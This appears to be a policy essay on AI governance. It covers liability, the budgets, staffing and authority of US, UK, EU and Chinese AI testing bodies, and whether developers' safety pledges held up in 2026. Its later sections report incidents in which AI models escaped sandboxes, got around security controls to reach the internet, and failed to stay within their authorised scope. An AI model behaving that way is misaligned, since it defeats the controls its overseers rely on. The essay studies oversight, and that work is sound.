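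Internal auditors would probably review the file months later rather than intervene that weekend. They would compare it with the company's safety framework and tell the board what they found. A manager who expects this has a reason to follow the framework, or at least to write down why she departed from it. The board also gets an account from somebody who doesn't work for her. Auditing has little effect if directors ignore the reports or if the framework is too vague to violate.

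Directors may not dare to support a delay if shareholders who lose money could replace them. A company can reduce this pressure by letting a foundation or trust appoint some directors, or by adopting a legal form that allows the board to weigh a public purpose against profit. But the company may give up these protections when it needs capital. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and, as Just Security recounts, announced a "capped-profit" model just over three years later to invest more in computing power and staff.

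Protected reporting lets a tester raise concerns without going through the manager. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the cord on Toyota's production lines, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment. They want decisions at AI companies to be challenged by people whose pay and promotion don't depend on the outcome. The company would record each challenge before making the decision. An outside supervisor would know who raised the challenge, but the public would not.

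Employee reporting can also deter companies from falsifying records. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic of the food safety rules who warned that companies had little to discourage them from falsifying records when whistleblowers had no protection. Protecting employees who report makes concealment riskier, even if the regulator rarely visits. This matters more in AI than in meat processing, because an inspector walking through an AI company is less likely to spot a missing test than one walking through a meat plant.

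### When is a delay cheaper than a lawsuit?

Liability changes the manager's decision by making the company pay for the harm it causes. Suppose fixing the safeguard would delay the release and cost the company $200 million in lost sales, while releasing the model now would carry a 1 per cent chance of an accident that causes $50 billion of damage. Suppose also that the delay would remove this risk, that the company would be liable for all the damage and that it cares only about money.

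The expected payout from releasing now is 1 per cent of $50 billion, or $500 million. The delay costs only $200 million, so the company waits.

But suppose the company has only $10 billion in assets. It can't pay more than it has, so its expected payout falls to $100 million. Releasing now becomes the cheaper choice for the company, although society still expects to lose $500 million. If C is the cost of the delay, p the probability of an accident, H the harm and A the company's assets, it will delay only if:

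C < p × min(H, A)

In this example, the company would need more than $20 billion in assets to have enough financial reason to wait because of liability. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Large developers can probably pay for ordinary accidents, so for them the problem arises mainly with catastrophes.

Proving who caused the harm is also difficult. If a company could pay the full $50 billion but a court had only a 30 per cent chance of tracing the accident to its model, the company's expected payout would be $150 million, and it would still release the model on Monday.

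Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examines two remedies for the asset limit. One is a law requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they do anything dangerous. In the example, a minimum somewhat above $20 billion would be enough to make the company wait. But this minimum could also exclude a poorer company whose activities were worth the risk.

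The law could instead require the company to insure against the full $50 billion. If the insurer can see whether the company has fixed the safeguard, it will charge about $500 million more when the company hasn't, and the company will choose the delay. If the insurer can't tell, it will charge the same either way. The company then has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer would pay the $10 billion the company would otherwise lose. Shavell similarly concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they can't.

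Insurers would therefore need engineers who could judge a developer's safeguards, and they would recruit from the same small group as governments. They may also refuse to cover the largest losses. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some harms, which means a victim would not have to prove carelessness. For catastrophes that nobody can insure, it recommends expanding punitive damages. A company bankrupted by a catastrophe couldn't pay these damages, so they would have to deter developers beforehand, perhaps through large awards after smaller accidents with the same cause.

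### Does competition punish the careful company?

A company that delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. In the liability example, if a rival released a similar model during the delay, the delay could cost the company $600 million instead of $200 million. Even a company able to pay for the whole accident would then prefer to release, because its expected payout is only $500 million. If the rival's model had the same weakness, the delay might not protect the public either.

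Rosenbacke and colleagues try to avoid this problem by starting with reforms that place little burden on developers. A company can publish who has the power to stop a model without slowing down or revealing anything about the model's abilities, though it has to accept some paperwork and criticism. This answers the competition objection to publishing that information, but the objection still applies when the named person wants to use the power and a rival is about to launch.

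Some safety measures also help the company. A developer that guards its algorithms protects its lead over competitors as well as the public. A Massachusetts law required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry out the plans. About 80 per cent of surveyed facilities reported completing at least some of the projects they identified, according to Coglianese and Lazer. The survey doesn't show how many projects the facilities left undone because the work was expensive. Developers may similarly adopt better security and record-keeping without much pressure, but they have less reason to accept a long delay.

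Liability can help with delays because it applies to competitors too. If every developer in a market faces the same expected payout, a careful developer is at less of a disadvantage. But a national law can't impose that liability on rivals outside its jurisdiction, and companies can't create it by reforming themselves.

### Can outsiders trust standards that companies set for themselves?

A company may choose standards it already meets. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no American law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. ARI, an advocacy group that wants enforceable federal rules, says the three leading developers have each walked back or worked around their own commitments in the past two years.

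Management-based regulation offers a partial answer. The government decides what a company's plan must achieve and lets the company choose the methods. The criteria still have to be precise enough for inspectors to enforce consistently, but not so detailed that companies lose the flexibility that made the approach attractive. Vague criteria may also make inspectors easier to capture.

Governments can also approve plans before companies use them, but this takes staff. In Coglianese and Lazer's comparison of rules for fish processors, Canada required advance approval, while the poorly funded American regulator checked plans later. There are far fewer frontier developers than fish processors, so advance approval may be more practical in AI if officials understand the plans.

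Voluntary promises are harder to check because a company can make them mainly for publicity. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to replace general assurances with claims that outsiders can test. A company should name the person responsible for a decision, say when the arrangement began and publish a number that others can measure, such as how long its checks took. It should also show that somebody has used the power to stop a system, or has tested that power in front of independent observers. An observer wouldn't need to understand much about the model to confirm that a drill halted a training run. But a successful drill doesn't prove that the company would stop a profitable model during a dispute.

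Third-party auditors could examine developers more closely and save the government some work. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that auditors may be lenient to satisfy the companies that pay them, so officials would still need enough expertise to check the audits.

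## What capacity do governments have now?

Some governments already employ people who could check those audits, but few of them can act on what they find. The American and British testing bodies depend on companies' cooperation. The European Union's AI Office has strong legal powers but a small staff. In China, the regulator that clears AI services for release is separate from the institutes that study the dangers of frontier models.

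### What Congress pays for testing

Congress gave CAISI, the US testing centre, $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy news site Transformer, puts this year's total at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

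In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would give the centre a basis in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Testing would remain voluntary and the centre could not regulate companies, according to Modern Action, a website that summarises legislation.

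Obernolte himself calls $20 million insufficient. At a hearing in July he estimated that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year". He had offered the committee an amendment for that sum but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer's sources also say a House rule capped the bill at $20 million, so the figure may reflect that rule more than any estimate of what the work would cost.

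A larger draft bill, which Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would provide $300 million over three years and let the centre pay some experts above normal government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The centre would also license the private bodies that audit developers. But the draft would override many state AI laws, and Transformer wrote in July that this had almost ended the bill's chances of passing in the current Congress.

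### From CAISI to CAISSI

The centre had trouble with its leadership as well as its budget in 2026. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

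On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers submit models for federal review before release. The review is voluntary, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026). Under the process Asia Society describes, national security agencies, in coordination with CAISI, are to design a classified test of a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. A model with advanced enough abilities becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before release. The order gave CAISI a part in the process but put other agencies in charge.

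The reported instruction to pause publication came a week later. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, the pause was to last while agencies put the order into effect. The centre still published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, which found that a new Chinese model had roughly the same overall abilities as one OpenAI had released six months earlier. A letter on the website of the Office of Senator Budd (2026) had praised this kind of public comparison with China. One report is too little evidence to establish a policy, but the centre could evidently still do the technical work and publish at least some of it.

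Fall resigned about three months after taking the job. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Raman, who heads the standards institute that houses the centre, also became the centre's acting director.

By the autumn, after Trump had begun to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its official web page still describes voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations. The page also lists the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which gives the agency a reason to defend the companies it tests.

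On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, a few days after leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), although Ferguson's commission has its own enforcement powers.

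The Force may try some of the checking that CAISSI cannot do. Scott Kupor, another of its leaders, said in October that it was considering how to verify companies' safety claims independently. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. Officials would need technical staff for this work, and CAISSI is the obvious place to find them.

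On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that CAISI officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who did not want to be named. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that displease the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a White House that pays attention to test results also has more reason to control them.

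### How expert testers came to have little influence

The Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre CAISI, imposed the June restrictions on Anthropic's models. CAISI seems to have tested the model in question days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. He later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Transformer nevertheless concludes that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the outcome.

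The decision reportedly emerged from a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI also had only a marginal role when the administration first delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The reporting on these events relies partly on anonymous sources, so CAISI's evidence may have mattered more in private than it appeared to.

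Still, officials could easily leave the centre out. A test can show that someone can defeat a model's safeguards, but it can't settle whether the government should respond by barring foreigners from the model. Somebody has to make that judgement, and in June the officials who run export controls had the power to issue the order. They had no legal duty to ask for CAISI's opinion or explain why they disagreed with it. With publication paused, they also ran little risk that Congress or the press would compare their decision with the test results.

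More evaluators would not have solved these problems. A law could require officials to obtain the centre's assessment before restricting a model and to give written reasons if they depart from it. That would cost much less than a large testing staff. Elected leaders would still make the final decision, but they would have to have the technical evidence when they made it.

### Britain's influence without powers

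The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no direct regulatory powers either, yet it appears to have considerably more influence than CAISI. According to Transformer, developers' published safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that AISI gave developers findings they could use, though it doesn't prove that its tests were better, because companies choose what to include.

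AISI also has connections that the American centre lacks. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. AISI can therefore get its findings to people with power, even though it has none itself. But such connections can disappear when people change jobs, and a developer could still release a model after AISI had found a serious flaw in it.

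AISI recruited quickly. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It could pay more than the civil service typically does and hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. Its founders had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. It also began with £100 million, a large head start on other testing bodies.

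Transformer puts AISI's current funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The ratios probably differ because only Transformer's includes the American loan. Six times $15 million with the loan is $90 million, and eight times $10 million without it is $80 million, so both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. This is an inference from news reports, not an official figure.

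### How many evaluators could the United States afford?

The number of evaluators a budget can support is

N = B / c

where B is the annual budget and c is the yearly cost of one evaluator. At the federal pay cap of about $195,000, adding half as much again for benefits, premises and equipment brings the cost to about $300,000. Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn far more, so a second scenario assumes a salary of $500,000, which comes to $750,000 with the same additions.

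| Annual budget | Evaluators at $300,000 each | Evaluators at $750,000 each |
|---|---:|---:|
| $10 million (fiscal 2026) | 33 | 13 |
| $20 million (H.R. 9363) | 66 | 26 |
| $100 million (Obernolte's estimate) | 333 | 133 |

At salaries of $500,000, $20 million would pay for fewer evaluators than $10 million does at the federal cap. If Congress doubled the centre's budget and let it pay those salaries, the centre could end up with a smaller team, though probably a more experienced one.

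These numbers are also optimistic, because they leave nothing for managers, lawyers or large amounts of computing power. If Britain's AISI spends $80 million to $90 million a year and still has about 90 technical staff, it spends roughly $0.9 million to $1 million per technical employee, including these support costs. At that rate, $10 million would support about ten technical staff, and $100 million would support 100 or slightly more. Ten evaluators testing five companies' models would mean two per company.

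H.R. 9363 also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. In the larger draft bill, that phrase describes people whom the centre could pay above the normal limits. If it means the same in H.R. 9363, the cap would apply to the people who are hardest to recruit. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

### Does the EU have enough staff to use its powers?

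Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, order corrections and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The office has few staff for this work, though reports count them differently.

Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news report from August, cites a Commission official who puts the office's total staff at about 145. A researcher it quotes estimates that about 35 of them supervise the most powerful models and that this work alone will probably need more than 150. On this estimate, that team would have to grow more than fourfold.

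Other counts support the lower figure. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* cites Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen as saying that the AI safety unit has slightly more than 40 people. The counts may differ because they were taken on different dates or because only one includes support staff.

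The gap looks smaller if the count includes the regulation and compliance unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units had 71 people and expected about 40 more posts in 2027. These posts are probably largely for the 38 additional staff that Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July. If the office fills them all, the two units will have about 111 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, so the office would still be about 50 short.

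Filling the posts may be harder than funding them. In autumn 2025 the office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn more than $1 million. It could hire only EU citizens and faced pressure to balance nationalities. Recruitment took several months, and Transformer reports that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. At least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

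The office has also had trouble getting information. Before its powers took effect, it and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that Europe learned from a company blog that OpenAI's agents had escaped. The office can now demand access, but it needs engineers who know what to ask for.

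A demand may also cause political problems. The Trump administration has reacted sharply when European digital rules have affected American companies. Michael McNamara, another member of the parliament, fears that the administration will treat enforcement of the AI law as an attack on American commercial interests. The office is part of the European Commission, which also manages relations with Washington, so the office's engineers may not make the final decision on whether to fine an American developer.

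### China's filing system

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content, data security and algorithms. Companies must file and register generative AI services with CAC, and Asia Society calls this system the country's primary clearance mechanism for such services. Developers of the large language models behind these services must also undergo security assessments. CAC works on the assessments with technical bodies such as the national computer emergency response team.

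CAC therefore has a power that the American and British testing bodies lack. It also has a direct route to the country's leadership. Cai Qi, one of the most senior members of the Communist Party and a close associate of Xi Jinping, sits on the party commission above CAC. Asia Society expects CAC's warnings about AI to reach China's leaders quickly.

But CAC's main expertise is in controlling information. Its director is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. An official who is good at finding forbidden political content may not know how to test whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. In September 2025, a national standards committee working under CAC's guidance published a framework that covers and grades risks from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It gives officials a common way to describe these dangers, but China still has no single agency with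 both the expertise to test for them and the authority to respond.

Much of China's relevant expertise is in research institutes. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has published a framework for managing frontier risks. It belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents itself abroad as a counterpart to AI safety institutes. The association does not test models, although several of its members do. Asia Society finds no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with developers as CAISI's testers have. Other ministries control industrial policy, public security and economic planning, so several of them could have a stake in a worrying test result without any one being required to act.

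### What holds each government back

The comparison below gives the latest available date for each part of capacity. "Mid-2026" refers to accounts from June to August.

| Part of capacity | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Some of Washington's strongest AI testers, per Transformer (July 2026) | About 90 technical staff out of 250, per Transformer (August 2025) | About 35 staff on the most powerful models, per Dagens PS (August 2026) | Mostly in research institutes, per Asia Society (mid-2026) |
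| Information | Voluntary access; many results unpublished (November 2026) | Voluntary access; developers report some findings (mid-2026) | Power to demand documents and access (from August 2026) | Filings and security assessments (mid-2026) |
| Money | $10 million, plus part of a loan (fiscal 2026) | Roughly $80–90 million a year, inferred from press ratios (2026) | €46.5 million in funding, per Transformer (autumn 2025) | Spread across several bodies (mid-2026) |
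| Legal authority | Testing centre has none over releases (November 2026) | AISI has no direct regulatory powers (July 2026) | Corrective orders and fines (from August 2026) | CAC can require clearance (mid-2026) |
| Independence | Staff told to report informally to the White House, per Associated Press (November 2026) | Close links to the prime minister (July 2026) | Office sits within the Commission (August 2026) | CAC answers to party leaders (mid-2026) |

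Britain mainly lacks authority. AISI has the money and the freedom to recruit, and more testers would probably find more flaws. But it cannot make developers hand over their models or fix the flaws it finds, so its success depends on companies continuing to cooperate when acting on its findings would cost them money.

In the EU, pay scales and hiring rules limit regulatory capacity more than anything else. The AI Office already has the legal authority to regulate, and the Commission plans to add posts. A larger budget would help only if the office could offer better salaries or recruit faster. The Commission could speed up recruitment without changing the AI law.

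China's difficulty is that authority and expertise sit in different institutions. Its leaders could narrow this gap by giving one of the testing institutes a formal role in CAC's assessments. Independence would still be a problem, because the institute might hesitate to report a danger in a model the party considered important to economic growth or national security.

The US government's AI evaluation team needs more money, but it needs independence and authority first. At British levels of spending per technical employee, $100 million could expand the team from a handful of evaluators to about a hundred. But the White House could ignore the larger team as easily as it ignored the smaller one in June, unless the director were protected, the team had a right to publish, and other officials had some duty to consider its findings.

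## Have developers' own reforms held under pressure?

While governments build regulatory capacity, the public relies largely on rules that AI companies have written for themselves. A company can follow such a rule for years if it never conflicts with the company's interests, so the useful evidence comes from occasions when following the rule would have meant losing money or a lead over competitors.

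A governance reform has held under pressure if it changed a decision in which the company had a lot at stake, and if the company kept the reform when doing so meant a serious sacrifice. Delaying a model that the company couldn't have launched anyway doesn't count. Outsiders can judge this only roughly, because companies announce their policies but rarely publish the decisions those policies changed. A rule may have worked several times, unreported, before the public hears that the company has dropped it.

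### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had such a safety framework. The policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". Many readers took this to mean Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

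The policy did change the company's behaviour. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing staff to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons content, which were required for ASL-3, the policy's third safety level. The company put the ASL-3 safeguards into use in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

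But Anthropic also adjusted its standards as they came due. In the month it activated ASL-3, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. On 10 February, it announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, defined as fully doing the work of an entry-level researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this threshold with a higher one, which a model reaches if it can compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had already published a report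 on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6, so it did not use the change to avoid that work. Still, it removed the lower threshold when its models appeared close to crossing it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also dropped the implied promise to pause. It requires the company to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither duty applies when several companies are level and one of them is careless, which is when a promise to pause would be hardest to keep.

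Anthropic says competition had not yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, though it thought this likely enough to prepare for. The pledge therefore failed the second half of the test, but unusually, the company withdrew it before facing that choice.

### Was dropping the pledge reasonable?

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If the careful companies stop while the others continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. A pause might then seriously harm Anthropic without making anyone safer.

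Anthropic also found its own thresholds hard to use. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared before the trial ended. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments or competitors that action was needed.

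Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts the same incentive for a firm that must act on any danger it finds.

Critics reply that a promise is useful only if it holds when circumstances are difficult. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. Another says the change broke a promise that people had relied on when choosing careers. Karnofsky answers that he had always expected large revisions and that his earlier writing on such commitments had allowed for escape clauses.

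The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The pledge was always conditional, but the condition was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct people who believed the pledge was binding.

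They opposed the change at first but became more favorable. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much danger its models added. They also value what Anthropic introduced in exchange: published reports on overall risk every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. But these goals aren't binding, and Anthropic mostly grades itself. In October it announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met one of them early. The company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters and compared its findings with those of outside bounty hunters. Meeting that goal took work, but it didn't require the company to hold back a product.

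Anthropic's explanation of its original plan matters more to the question of which reform should come first than the dispute over its good faith does. Anthropic had hoped that its own safeguards would set an example, and that by the time models became much more dangerous, governments would help with protections no company could provide alone, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services. A RAND report that Anthropic cites describes this level of security as currently impossible and likely to require help from the national security community. Part of the plan worked, since California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish safety frameworks. But the federal government did not adopt the stronger measures that the later stages needed. A defender of the new policy in the same discussion concedes that the original approach depended heavily on regulation,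 which he now considers extremely unlikely. This is evidence that a developer can go first on transparency and modest safeguards, but that its more expensive promises may not last unless a government eventually imposes them on every developer.

### Who can overrule the executives?

A policy is easier to abandon if the people who find it inconvenient can also rewrite it. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy and must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a TIME report, chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved version 3.0 unanimously. The structure therefore did not protect the pledge, though the directors may have agreed with the reasons for dropping it.

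The Trust has a small role in ordinary decisions. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, then inform the board and the Trust. Both bodies must approve the decision beforehand only if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous. That exception is useful because competition makes this argument the most tempting excuse. In April, version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review of a risk report and veto the choice of reviewers.

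The Trust may come under more pressure now that Anthropic has public shareholders. When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision survived the stock market listing, the trustees' independence depends partly on shareholders choosing not to use it.

A more direct test came in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The episode shows that employees and investors can reverse a decision that a board has the legal power to make. But the dispute was about the directors' trust in Altman, so it doesn't show what would happen if a board blocked a dangerous model.

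OpenAI planned to free its business from its non-profit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October, it restructured the business as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to halt a release. Under the terms agreed with the attorneys general, directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions.

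This arrangement survived when OpenAI had strong financial reasons to end it, largely because state officials could have challenged the restructuring. They could have done so with lawyers and existing charity law, without being able to test a model. But most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, which makes it harder to tell whether the Foundation would oppose the company. The committee's power over releases is also hard to judge, because it isn't clear whether the committee ordered any of OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

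### What explains the pauses of 2026?

In August, OpenAI slowed the training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links this to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where engineers test it. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (2026), describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet. The company says this second pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage (Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026).

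The incidents are the simplest explanation for both pauses. Internal governance still mattered, because someone at OpenAI had to decide that the incidents justified stopping, and a worse-run company might have repaired the sandbox and carried on. But OpenAI began the summer with a safety framework and a committee that could halt releases, and it stopped training only after its controls failed.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, is better evidence for internal checks. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope during tests. The company apparently found the problem before release and gave up a product because of it. But the decision came days after the September pause, when another public failure would have been especially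 damaging, and the same test result might have led to a different decision in a quieter month.

The effect of government pressure is harder to assess. The federal government had barely responded to the summer's incidents by mid-September, so it doesn't appear to have ordered the pauses. But the administration had forced Anthropic's models offline in June and had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so executives could reasonably expect officials to intervene again after another incident, perhaps more crudely. A government can influence companies through this threat without much expertise, though companies may then pay more attention to how things look to officials than to the dangers themselves.

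Anthropic's decision in November had no such obvious trigger. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models and would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the training delay proactive and not a response to a security or safety problem. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when new investors were watching its growth.

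The delay appears to have changed what Anthropic's staff worked on. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were moving, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic will recover some of the lost time. The company had also just raised $81.3 billion from its share offering, which made a short delay easier to afford.

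This is the best recent example of a developer giving something up without an immediate crisis, but it is weaker evidence for developer governance. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had removed its implied duty to pause. In April, version 3.1 of its policy made clear that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it did. Amodei could presumably have decided not to pause without breaking any published commitment, and a successor might decide differently. Scripps News attributes the decision to him and his company and does not mention the Trust. A funder who wanted more restraint of this kind would have to find a way to make it depend less on who runs the company.

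In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi judges that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now want common rules. OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require testing and to let a regulator block dangerous releases.

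### Letting evaluators inside

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-level access. By November, Anthropic had begun working with them, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, welcomed the general direction, but Rosenbacke and colleagues record no matching commitment from either.

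Public alarm after the summer's incidents probably helped produce these pledges. Amodei describes another pressure, from recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that other companies then become much more interested in the practice. This pressure may work well for measures that are a minor burden compared with losing a good engineer, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up a major release.

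In ordinary outside reviews, the company decides what reviewers see, a problem that embedded evaluators could solve. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's executives, board or Trust judge whether both conditions apply. An embedded evaluator might notice a danger before it reached a report.

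But these evaluators cannot make a company stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories an outsider can ask questions, warn or publish, but the company can still go ahead. The pledges have changed who can see inside two companies. They will pass the harder half of the test only if an evaluator objects to something profitable and still has the same access a month later.

### Scoring companies against their promises

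Individual cases can mislead because people remember dramatic reversals and rarely hear about promises kept. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) covers the 16 companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The researchers wrote a detailed scoring guide for each commitment and graded the companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

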